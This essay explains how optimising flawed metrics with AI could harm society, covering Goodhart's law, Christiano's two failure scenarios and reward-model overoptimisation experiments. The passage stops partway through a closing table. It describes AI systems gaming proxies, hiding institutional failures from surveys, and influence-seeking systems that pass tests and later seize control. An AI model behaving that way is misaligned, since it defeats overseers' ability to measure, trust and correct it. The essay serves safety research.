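# How optimising flawed metrics with capable AI could leave a society worse off

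## The argument in five steps

Some researchers in AI safety argue that a society which increasingly hands its decisions to machine-learning systems will get what it can measure but slowly lose what it values and cannot measure. The systems would improve the metrics their owners chose, and the owners would discover late, or never, that those metrics no longer reflected what they wanted. This could happen even if nobody built a malicious machine and none of the machines broke down.

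In this argument, a goal is what people want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy, or metric, is a measurable quantity that people use in the goal's place. For example, a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, but it can't measure understanding directly, so it sets an examination and watches the marks. Most of the time the marks serve well enough, because pupils who understand more tend to score higher. But a teacher whose pay depends on the marks can raise them either by explaining fractions better or by drilling the class on ten years of past papers, and the drilling may work faster. To optimise is to search the available options for the ones that score best. The harder the teacher searches (the more *optimisation pressure* she applies), the more likely she is to find methods that raise the marks and do little else.

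Machine learning automates this kind of search. A developer begins with a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and a way of scoring its output. Each time the model gives an answer, a training procedure shifts the values slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After many rounds the model scores well. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes this as training by trial and error, in which developers search for a model that does well on some objective without necessarily knowing how it produces its behaviour. Suppose a company trains a tutoring program to choose exercises, and scores it on the pupils' marks in the following week's test. The program will get better at raising those marks, but the pupils' understanding affects the training only through the marks.

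### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the failure of a measure under pressure, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country picked the one whose past relationship with national income, and so with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the breakdown, but that it was most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it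 for control purposes".

He meant it as a joke, and he says he based it on only limited observation and no deeper analysis. In Radix UK's *Big data*, an interviewer reports him as saying that he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research.

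The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, in versions that go back to 1969 and in a well-known 1979 paper. He argued that the more weight decision-makers place on an indicator, the more it invites corruption and distorts the activity it tracks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write that Campbell arguably came first. They also warn that people have explained Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. Here, the law means that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines aim at the measure. It does not give a rate at which the tracking fails or guarantee that it will fail.

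Goodhart attributes the tendency to two groups. The people whose behaviour the authorities want to control have a reason to adjust it to meet the target. The authorities want to show that they have hit the target they announced, so they may ignore any manipulation they see. This makes it risky to rely on the people in charge to notice a failing proxy, since the proxy often makes them look good.

### Christiano's "You get what you measure"

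Goodhart's law is about measures, but the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a larger claim about societies in *What failure looks like*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. He thought that failure would probably look different from what he called the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He described this failure in two parts, the first titled "You get what you measure".

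In his opening example, he wants Bob to vote for Alice. He can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, or he can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find actions that would lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods are powerful when success shows up soon and reliably in data, as a vote does.

Now suppose someone wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her victory would help to create the kind of society Bob wants. The helper gets no quick result showing whether the advice was good, and Bob himself may not know for decades. The helper therefore has to understand the question well enough to explain why the advice would lead to a good outcome. Data still matter, but the helper needs that understanding to interpret them.

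Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them figure out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

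The goals on the right are hard to measure for different reasons. Whether a crime happened is a matter of fact, so someone with better information could count it. People disagree about what makes a life good, so even a very careful survey would not settle the question. Better measurement can therefore do much more to narrow the gap between reported and actual crime than the gap between reported satisfaction and a good life.

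Organisations already find the goals on the left easier to pursue. Christiano argued that machine learning will widen the gap, because it lets people search through and try a huge number of possible actions. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want have real power to steer towards that future. As automated reasoning aimed at measurable targets grows stronger, their power shrinks by comparison. He expected people to respond by building proxies for what they care about, and those proxies to fail eventually. Firms would earn profits by manipulating customers, legislators would aim to appear to solve problems, and police forces would make the public feel safer by suppressing complaints.

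On this account, people would at first notice each failure and fix the proxy. Later, fixing proxies would become too complicated for human reasoning and would pass to processes that also work by trial and error against some measurable target, so the same problem would recur in the fixes. Meanwhile, many people really would be getting richer, and informed observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

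Christiano's whole argument is about what happens if people fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the discussion under the post, he said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Clarke's reconstruction

The post is a narrative, and its readers disagreed about what it committed its author to. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, restated Part I as a series of claims, which run roughly as follows:

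1. People already find easy-to-measure goals easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones.
2. Machine learning favours easy-to-measure goals further, as long as nobody has a satisfactory solution to intent alignment.
3. People design measurable proxies for what they care about, and deploy AI systems across society to optimise them.
4. People give those systems more and more influence, until the systems may in effect be making the decisions.
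5. The proxies come apart from the goals, at a point when people can no longer take the influence back.

The claim about the present is the most secure of these. It holds if feedback helps people improve and if they get more of it on some goals than on others, and even critics of the larger argument tend to accept both. Commenting on Christiano's post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the story was about the future at all, since it seemed to him to describe a decline already under way. Tobias Baumann agreed that people, especially in organisations, often optimise for what is easy to measure, but he asked why, if the problem is perennial, we should expect powerful AI to make it worse.

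The only reply to this objection is that machine learning helps more with measurable goals than with hard-to-measure ones. If AI made police forces ten times better at both lowering reported crime and preventing crime, measurable goals would gain no new advantage. Christiano thought AI would help measurable goals more because "machine learning" refers largely to methods that try many things and do more of what works, or that pick whichever option a model predicts will work. Both need a result to check against. Baumann regarded this as a limitation of contemporary methods, and expected a system with general intelligence to manage hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano accepted that nothing about AI in general makes it better suited to measurable goals, but added that getting past the limitation would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

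That exchange shows why the second claim includes the condition about intent alignment. A sufficiently capable system that truly tried to do what its operators wanted could help Bob decide. Without such a system, developers can only select for results that they know how to score. Clarke worries in a footnote that the story could come true even if intent alignment were solved, but leaves that possibility for another time.

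Deployment across society depends less on the technology than on the organisations that buy it. A police force or a firm will adopt a system only if the proxy it optimises looks good enough at the time. Clarke also assumes that AI will become responsible for a very large fraction of the economy, which the original post implies but does not state. How fast this could happen is disputed. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, because AI methods, the applications built on them, and the adoption of those applications each advance on their own timescale. Slow adoption would not refute the argument, but it would give people longer to see a proxy fail before much depended on it. Christiano also thought the danger was greater where progress is fast.

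People can use an AI system without handing it influence. A police chief who reads a forecast of burglaries and then decides where to send patrols is still making the decision. If her officers simply go wherever the software directs, she has given up that decision, even though she is still formally in charge. According to Whittlestone and Clarke, AI systems must become capable enough to make automating most of the tasks in the economy both possible and desirable before this transfer can happen on a large scale. *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts instead that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

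Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in a comment on Christiano's post. He wrote that Part I seems to assume that human reasoning stays about as powerful as it is now, whereas people might well use AI to improve it. The objection has force, but people could reason better than they do today and still fall behind automated systems that improve faster.

The final claim is that a proxy's failure causes a lasting loss only if it happens, or is discovered, after the proxy has become hard to replace. An earlier failure is a setback, because people can still choose a better proxy. Whittlestone and Clarke warn that if nobody notices such failures until AI systems are integral to the running of society, correcting them may be very costly or even impossible. Clarke proposes five causes that could lead to this, including competition between organisations and the loss of human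 skills.

Carl Shulman doubted that a society could remain for long in the partly controlled state that Part I describes. In the discussion of Christiano's post, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation of social-media users for clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, he argued, they would eventually lose nearly all control over the future. The commenter SoerenMind replied that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so the plan works best if people can check the solutions. Checking them requires measuring their quality, so a society that could reliably tell good alignment work from work that merely looks good would already have solved part of the measurement problem.

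Someone who accepts the first three claims but rejects the last two would expect a world in which many institutions serve their metrics better than their purposes, but people can still repair the damage. The transfer of influence and the late failure turn this into *lock-in*, a state of society that persists for a very long time because nobody can change it. Clarke centres the inquiry on lock-in because AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in Part I, so the scenario is an existential risk in its own right only if the bad state lasts.

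### Part II, and a dispute over what Part I means

The second part of Christiano's post concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of internal strategies, which he calls policies, and keeps those that score well. Some policies might aim to gain influence. Once such a policy understands the world well enough, it will score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Testing does not easily remove it, because passing the test serves the same aim. These systems could behave usefully for years and then stop, most likely during a war, a natural disaster or another shock, when people could not recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano called this failure "going out with a bang" and the gradual failure of Part I "going out with a whimper".

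A perfect metric, one that always agreed with the goal, would solve the problem in Part I, where AI systems deliver what people measure, but not the problem in Part II, because an influence-seeking system would also score well on that metric for as long as it suited the system. The two dangers are harder to separate in practice. Christiano saw no clean division between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy, and he thought influence-seeking systems could abruptly turn the world of Part I into something much worse.

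Shulman complained that the post made the outcome sound too mild. He cited as evidence a Vox article whose author seemed to think that neither scenario involved robot armies taking control. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II. For Part I, he still thought that developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, and that recordings of their behaviour would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. But he conceded that Part I is misleading about timing. He expected a takeover to follow soon after the events it describes, perhaps within about a year, because he expected technological change to be accelerating sharply by then. The post's "slow-rolling catastrophe" might therefore seem quite fast to someone living through it.

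Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, at first took Part I to be about narrow tools, meaning systems without goals of their own that are trained on simple metrics and that organisations adopt under competitive pressure. He found that scenario implausible, because a system would need general reasoning and long-range planning to hide a police force's failures from surveys and studies while people tried to expose them. Ngo argued that a system with those abilities is already covered by the familiar worry about powerful AI agents with the wrong goals, and adds no separate danger.

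Christiano answered that he had not meant to make that distinction. The systems in Part I may understand the world in detail and plan within it. It is the developers who use trial and error. They select systems by results because they do not understand the systems' inner workings, and they can select this way only for results they can observe. Ngo then withdrew his reading. He marked the critique as one he no longer fully endorsed and removed it from a second copy of his essay.

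The correction rules out an easy objection to Part I, that narrow tools are too limited to do so much harm. It also brings Part I closer to older arguments about misaligned agents, as Ngo had suspected. He said he was now much more sympathetic to the argument, but he and Christiano still disagreed about how training generalises to new situations. Developers can score a system on tasks that take days or weeks. Ngo was not persuaded that the system would carry a preference for measurable results over to tasks that take years, because it might instead have learned to follow instructions as people intend them.

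## When a proxy and its goal come apart

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, but the argument about AI requires the stronger claim that people end up with less of what they wanted when machines optimise a measurable target harder. Whether this happens depends on why the proxy and the goal differ. Sometimes harder optimisation still produces more of the goal, though less than the score suggests. In other cases it produces nothing, or uses up things people already had.

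### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can destroy the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They picture a regulator who cannot observe the goal, so permits only states of the world in which the proxy exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold means greater optimisation pressure.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, so the recruits will probably play better than average. But they will rarely be the best players available, because ability depends on much besides height. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental of the four and unavoidable, because selecting on an inexact measure always means selecting partly for its errors.

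*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection moves into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. An engineer who has learned from ordinary storms how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane. The same error can occur with an accurate gauge if she fits a straight line to a relationship that only looks straight over the range she has observed. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

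In *causal Goodhart*, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. A less obvious case is a company that places its windmills using a map of wind speeds, which may have been accurate until the company built so many in one spot that they slowed the wind there.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other agents with their own aims. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras and killed them to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes. An agent can also exploit a metric without a reward from the regulator, by making high scores coincide with what the agent wants. Goodhart's own explanation, that people adjust their behaviour to meet a target, fits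 this category.

The four mechanisms often operate together, but some do more damage than others. Regressional Goodhart alone is much milder than the usual wording of Goodhart's law suggests.

### Selection with ordinary noise

Suppose a company must choose one of several product designs. Each design's true value is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company sees only a score, which is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and picks the design with the highest score.

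With 10 designs to choose from, the winner scores about 2.18 on average and is worth about 1.09. With 1,000 designs, these averages rise to about 4.58 and 2.29.

The winner is worth half its score because value and error vary equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are zero and both distributions are normal, the expected value of an option with score x is

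x × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had three times the variance of the value, the winner would be worth only a quarter of its score.

The gap between score and worth grows from 1.09 to 2.29 as the search widens, so a company that takes the score at face value will be increasingly disappointed. But the wider search still more than doubles the true worth of the design it chooses. If the company could see true values directly, it would get about 1.54 from 10 designs and 3.24 from 1,000, so the noise reduces the possible gain by about 29% in both cases. A company that knows the two variances can also correct its expectations by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This is why *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat.

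More optimisation therefore never hurts in this example, but it helps less and less. The best of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further improvement requires many more draws.

### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on how the errors are distributed. A distribution's tail contains its extreme values. The normal distribution has a thin tail, meaning that values far from the average are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. Height has a thin tail, while wealth has a heavy one. Two strangers with an enormous combined height are probably both tall, but if two strangers have an enormous combined wealth, one is probably a billionaire and the other could be anyone.

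Likewise, when a score is made up of value and error, and the errors have a heavy tail but the values don't, an enormous score almost always means an enormous error and is almost no evidence of the value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming that value and error are independent and that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's. As the threshold for an acceptable score rises, the average value of the options that pass it falls back to the average of all the options, which is what choosing at random would give. They also prove that if the error's tail is thin enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the options that pass rises without limit.

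Suppose the company's problem changes slightly, so that one design in 1,000 triggers a scoring fault that adds a random amount between 100 and 10,000 points. The fault is unrelated to the design's true value.

| Designs searched | Average worth of the winner, ordinary noise | Average worth of the winner, with scoring faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
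| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A search of 10 designs will almost never turn up a fault, but a search of 10,000 will almost certainly turn up several, and the design with the largest fault will win. The company would do best to stop after one or two hundred designs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a related result for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower true value, because some designs just above a high threshold got there partly on merit, while the very highest scores are nearly all due to error.

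Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scoring systems have heavy-tailed errors by examining two *reward models*, which are trained to predict human ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these predictions as the score when they train a language model. The researchers fed tens of thousands of texts to the reward models and plotted the scores. The scores for text written by a language model looked approximately normal. For random strings of text, the result from one of the reward models was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for very high-scoring strings and found none that scored high enough to matter. These findings suggest but don't prove that the errors had thin tails too. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could behave differently, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

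The worst outcome in the table is an average worth of zero, which is what the company would get by choosing at random. Independent errors can waste all the effort of optimisation, but they don't leave people worse off than if nobody had optimised. People end up worse off only if something makes high-scoring options systematically bad.

### Neglect of what the proxy leaves out

High scores become harmful when people give up something else they value to get them. Suppose a teacher can spend up to ten hours a week on examined topics (a hours) and discussion that no examination covers (b hours). The benefit to her pupils is ln(1+a) + ln(1+b), so each further hour of either activity helps them less than the one before. At first she spends 2 hours on examined topics and 5 on discussion, and leaves 3 unused. The school then begins to reward her only for the hours she spends on examined topics.

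| Hours on examined topics (a) | Hours on discussion (b) | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.30 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.40 |

She fills the unused hours first, and the pupils gain. With ten hours available, their benefit peaks at (5, 5). After that, every extra hour on examined topics comes out of discussion, and the benefit falls. It drops below its starting level once a exceeds about 9.2 hours.

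In this example, the school measures a perfectly, nobody cheats, and a is good for the pupils. But a rises steadily from 2 to 10, so it doesn't show the turning point. An inspector who sees only a would reasonably conclude that the policy is still working.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human and a powerful robot. The human cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the robot's objective. Limited resources restrict how high the attributes can go together, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot improves its objective step by step. In one example, the attributes are a platform's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the proxy objective includes only two of them. Whichever two it included, the robot eventually left the platform worse off than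 at the start.

Their main theorem establishes when this must happen. It has two conditions:

- For any level of welfare u, the feasible states that provide at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, if the robot fully optimises any fixed proxy that omits an attribute, welfare eventually falls below u, however low u is, as long as the omitted attribute can fall far enough for that u. The theorem holds whichever attributes the human mentions and whichever optimisation method the robot uses. Conversely, if the first condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to cause harm.

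The first condition is less unusual than it sounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the welfare gained from a little more of it, relative to how much of the constraint that uses up. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to welfare and to the constraint, and every attribute uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint per unit. In the teacher's case, an extra hour on examined topics is at first worth about 1/3 and an extra hour of discussion about 1/6, so the school is right to push for examined topics. At (5, 5) the two are equal, and after that the school is pushing for the one that is worth less.

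The second condition limits what the teacher's case can show. Nobody can spend less than zero hours on discussion, so the benefit cannot fall below 2.40. When a neglected good has a natural floor like this, a society can lose only what it had of it. For losses to be unlimited, the good must be able to keep getting worse, as trust can turn into hostility. If b could fall to −0.9 under the same formula, the final benefit would be 0.17, and at −0.99 it would be −2.12.

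The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy and an optimiser that never stops. It doesn't predict how soon the losses begin, and in the teacher's case they begin late. An institution with plenty of unused resources could optimise an incomplete metric for years with only good results.

### Experiments with reward models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the rise and fall of true performance in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared about 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

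They optimised for the proxy's score in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model itself, by trial and error, to write answers that score higher on the proxy.

To measure how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer the optimised model might give, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, and then averages these logarithms over the answers the new model actually gives. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection, the divergence works out at ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

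- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first term raises the gold score in proportion to d, and the β term eventually lowers it. Under the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

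In the example of the company choosing designs, the winner's true worth rises almost in proportion to d, from 1.09 at d = 1.18 to 2.29 at d = 2.43, as it would under the formula if β were zero. Gao and colleagues accordingly associate regressional Goodhart with α. Since ordinary noise can't make the true score fall, they attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the language model towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are usually better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

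Larger proxies trained on more comparisons were more robust to optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable model might have exploited the proxy sooner. But the researchers tried only two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

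The experiment used a model as its gold standard, so it measures the gap between a proxy and the judge it imitates, but not any gap between that judge and what people really want. The second kind of gap can arise, for example, when human raters approve answers that only look right.

Later researchers found similar curves in training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model, reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

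Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that the 2022 experiment had left open, namely how the amount of human feedback limits the benefit of optimisation. In their mathematical model, true values follow a normal distribution and the optimiser learns about them only through M pairwise comparisons. They proved that the gain in true value can't exceed

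σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the permitted divergence in nats, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the term that depends on the data, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. Each extra nat of useful optimisation requires roughly 2.7 times as many comparisons, and doubling the gain means quadrupling the logarithm. If 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, a gain twice as large would need something like a million million.

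They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted. The evidence for this exact form is weaker than the evidence for steeply diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons contained errors.

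In all these experiments, an AI model is the final judge of quality. The results establish that quality regularly rises and then falls as a learned proxy is optimised, and that the fall starts later with better proxies. They can't show where the peak would be for a proxy such as reported crime.

### When more optimisation is safe

More optimisation therefore always helps when the proxy's error is ordinary noise, and it usually helps at first when the proxy leaves out some goods or is a learned reward model.

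Few proxies are safe to optimise without limit. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and co-authors, who call a proxy *unhackable* if, roughly, scoring better on it can never make things worse by the true measure. Skalse and co-authors found that, trivial cases aside, an unhackable proxy must rank all possible courses of action exactly as the goal does.

People can manage with much less if they restrict how they use the proxy. Its errors should be unrelated to true value and have thin tails, so that a high score remains evidence of merit. The optimiser should search only among options similar to those for which people have checked that the proxy works. The proxy should include everything the optimiser could sacrifice for a better score, or something should prevent the optimiser from affecting anything the proxy omits. Nobody who can influence the score should have a reason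 to fake it.

A firm that picks the best of twenty suppliers by their delivery records may meet all of these conditions. A government that pays schools by exam results, and lets them reorganise the whole week around those results, fails to meet at least two, because schools have a reason to inflate the scores and any extra time spent on exam preparation is taken from everything else. The argument about AI and society is strongest in cases like the schools, where the optimiser can redirect a large share of the available resources and the neglected goods depend on those same resources. How many metrics are in use, or how fast they rise, matters much less.

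### Limiting the optimisation

If true performance rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they plotted the gold score. Outside the laboratory nobody has a gold score; if they did, they would optimise it directly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a stopping rule that doesn't need one. The rule treats the proxy and the true goal as directions in space, and the user sets the largest angle by which the two might differ. Training stops just before performance on some goal within that angle would begin to fall.

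The rule guarantees that true performance doesn't fall, as long as the user hasn't underestimated the angle, but it also gives up some improvement. Training slightly past the stopping point would harm only one of the possible goals and still improve most of the others, so the true goal would probably have benefited from more training. Stopping early also means accepting a lower proxy score, which is unattractive to an organisation whose rivals compete on that score.

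A penalty for moving away from a reference model has a similar purpose. In RLHF, developers commonly reduce the score by a multiple of the KL divergence, so that a change from the language model's starting behaviour pays off only if it raises the score by more than the penalty. In the 2022 experiments, such a penalty did no better than early stopping. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this could depend on the training settings.

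Kwa and colleagues found that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty for diverging from the reference model, while its answers get no better. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a million points to one strange string of text, which the reference model would produce once in a trillion answers. If training makes the string appear once in a million answers, the average score rises by a full point, but the divergence is only about 0.00001 nats, so the penalty is tiny. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same rise would require a divergence of at least half a nat.

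Such a policy is only one of many that would score well, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would usually find it. They prove that relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit if errors are independent and thin-tailed and true value has no upper limit. They also note that capping rewards prevents the catastrophic case. But if a good answer and an excellent one both reach the cap, they get the same score.

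A *quantiliser*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, takes the options that some trusted source would ordinarily produce, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the top one. If the company picked at random from the top 1% of a large pool of designs, its choice would be worth about 1.88 on average under ordinary noise, compared with 2.29 for the top-scoring design of 1,000. With the scoring faults, the faulty designs would all rank in the top 1% and make up a tenth of it. The average worth would still be about 1.72 however large the pool became, whereas the top-scoring design of 10,000 is worth nothing.

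A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% of its trusted source's options can make any option at most 100 times as likely as it was under that source. So a disaster that the source would cause once in a million choices would happen at most once in 10,000. That may still be too often if the system makes millions of choices. A quantiliser also can't find anything its source would never produce, which rules out many of the discoveries people want from powerful AI.

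Developers can update the proxy during optimisation instead of limiting how far the system goes. Between rounds, they can collect fresh human comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the true score, if α and β stayed constant across rounds. Retraining reduces the damage from optimising towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, but not the damage from ordinary noise.

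Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for neglect. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that a gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in welfare. The teacher, for example, would fill her idle hours and then stop. They acknowledge that this is difficult to build, because the robot would have to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it. The second is for the human to keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment. This works only if the robot never destroys one good without using the freed resources for another. Without that assumption, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing.

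To update the proxy in time, the human must know how much each neglected good currently matters. School leaders could learn this by sitting in on lessons and noticing that discussion had become scarce. This is much harder to learn for goods whose loss takes decades to show. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react before the old proxy starts to do harm.

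## Whether machine learning favours what can be measured

School leaders can stop an exam policy from going too far only if they learn in time how it is harming their pupils. AI might help them detect this harm as well as raise marks. The argument that AI could leave society worse off assumes that it will help much more with raising marks than with detecting harm.

The premise is that AI improves the pursuit of measurable goals faster than the pursuit of hard-to-measure ones, which can be true even if AI greatly improves both. A fixed lag is less serious than a difference in rates. If AI always reaches a given standard on hard-to-measure work two years after reaching it on measurable work, people need only be careful about which decisions they hand over during those two years. If progress on hard-to-measure work is slower, the gap keeps growing and waiting doesn't help.

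### Checked answers and judged answers

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check an answer by comparing it with a known result or running the model's code against a set of tests. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, developers use the result of this check as the training score for each attempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that people often can't demonstrate the right method for a task but can check the result of an attempt. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will succeed about ten times in 500, and training can build on those ten successes without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem.

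Training needs many attempts, so feedback has to be fast and cheap. In the experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a typical training run scored about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours. A person spending three minutes on each would need more than 3,000 hours.

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a reply to a worried friend is good, so developers use RLHF for work like this. RLHF trains a reward model that gives fast feedback, but its score only predicts what people would approve. Neither programmed checks nor RLHF can do much with a result that takes years to appear. Yin and colleagues' runs had 60 rounds of training, so a run would take 60 years if each round had to wait a year for its results.

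Even where automatic checkers work, they usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. Some researchers are trying to extend the method to other subjects. *RLPR* (2025) proposes rewarding a model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning, which removes the need for a checker but still requires someone to supply the reference answer.

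Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly, using the same small language model, with 4 billion parameters, and 5,000 prompts for each version. One version was trained on mathematics with checked answers, and another on open-ended conversation scored by a reward model.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Hard competition mathematics (AIME) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
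| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

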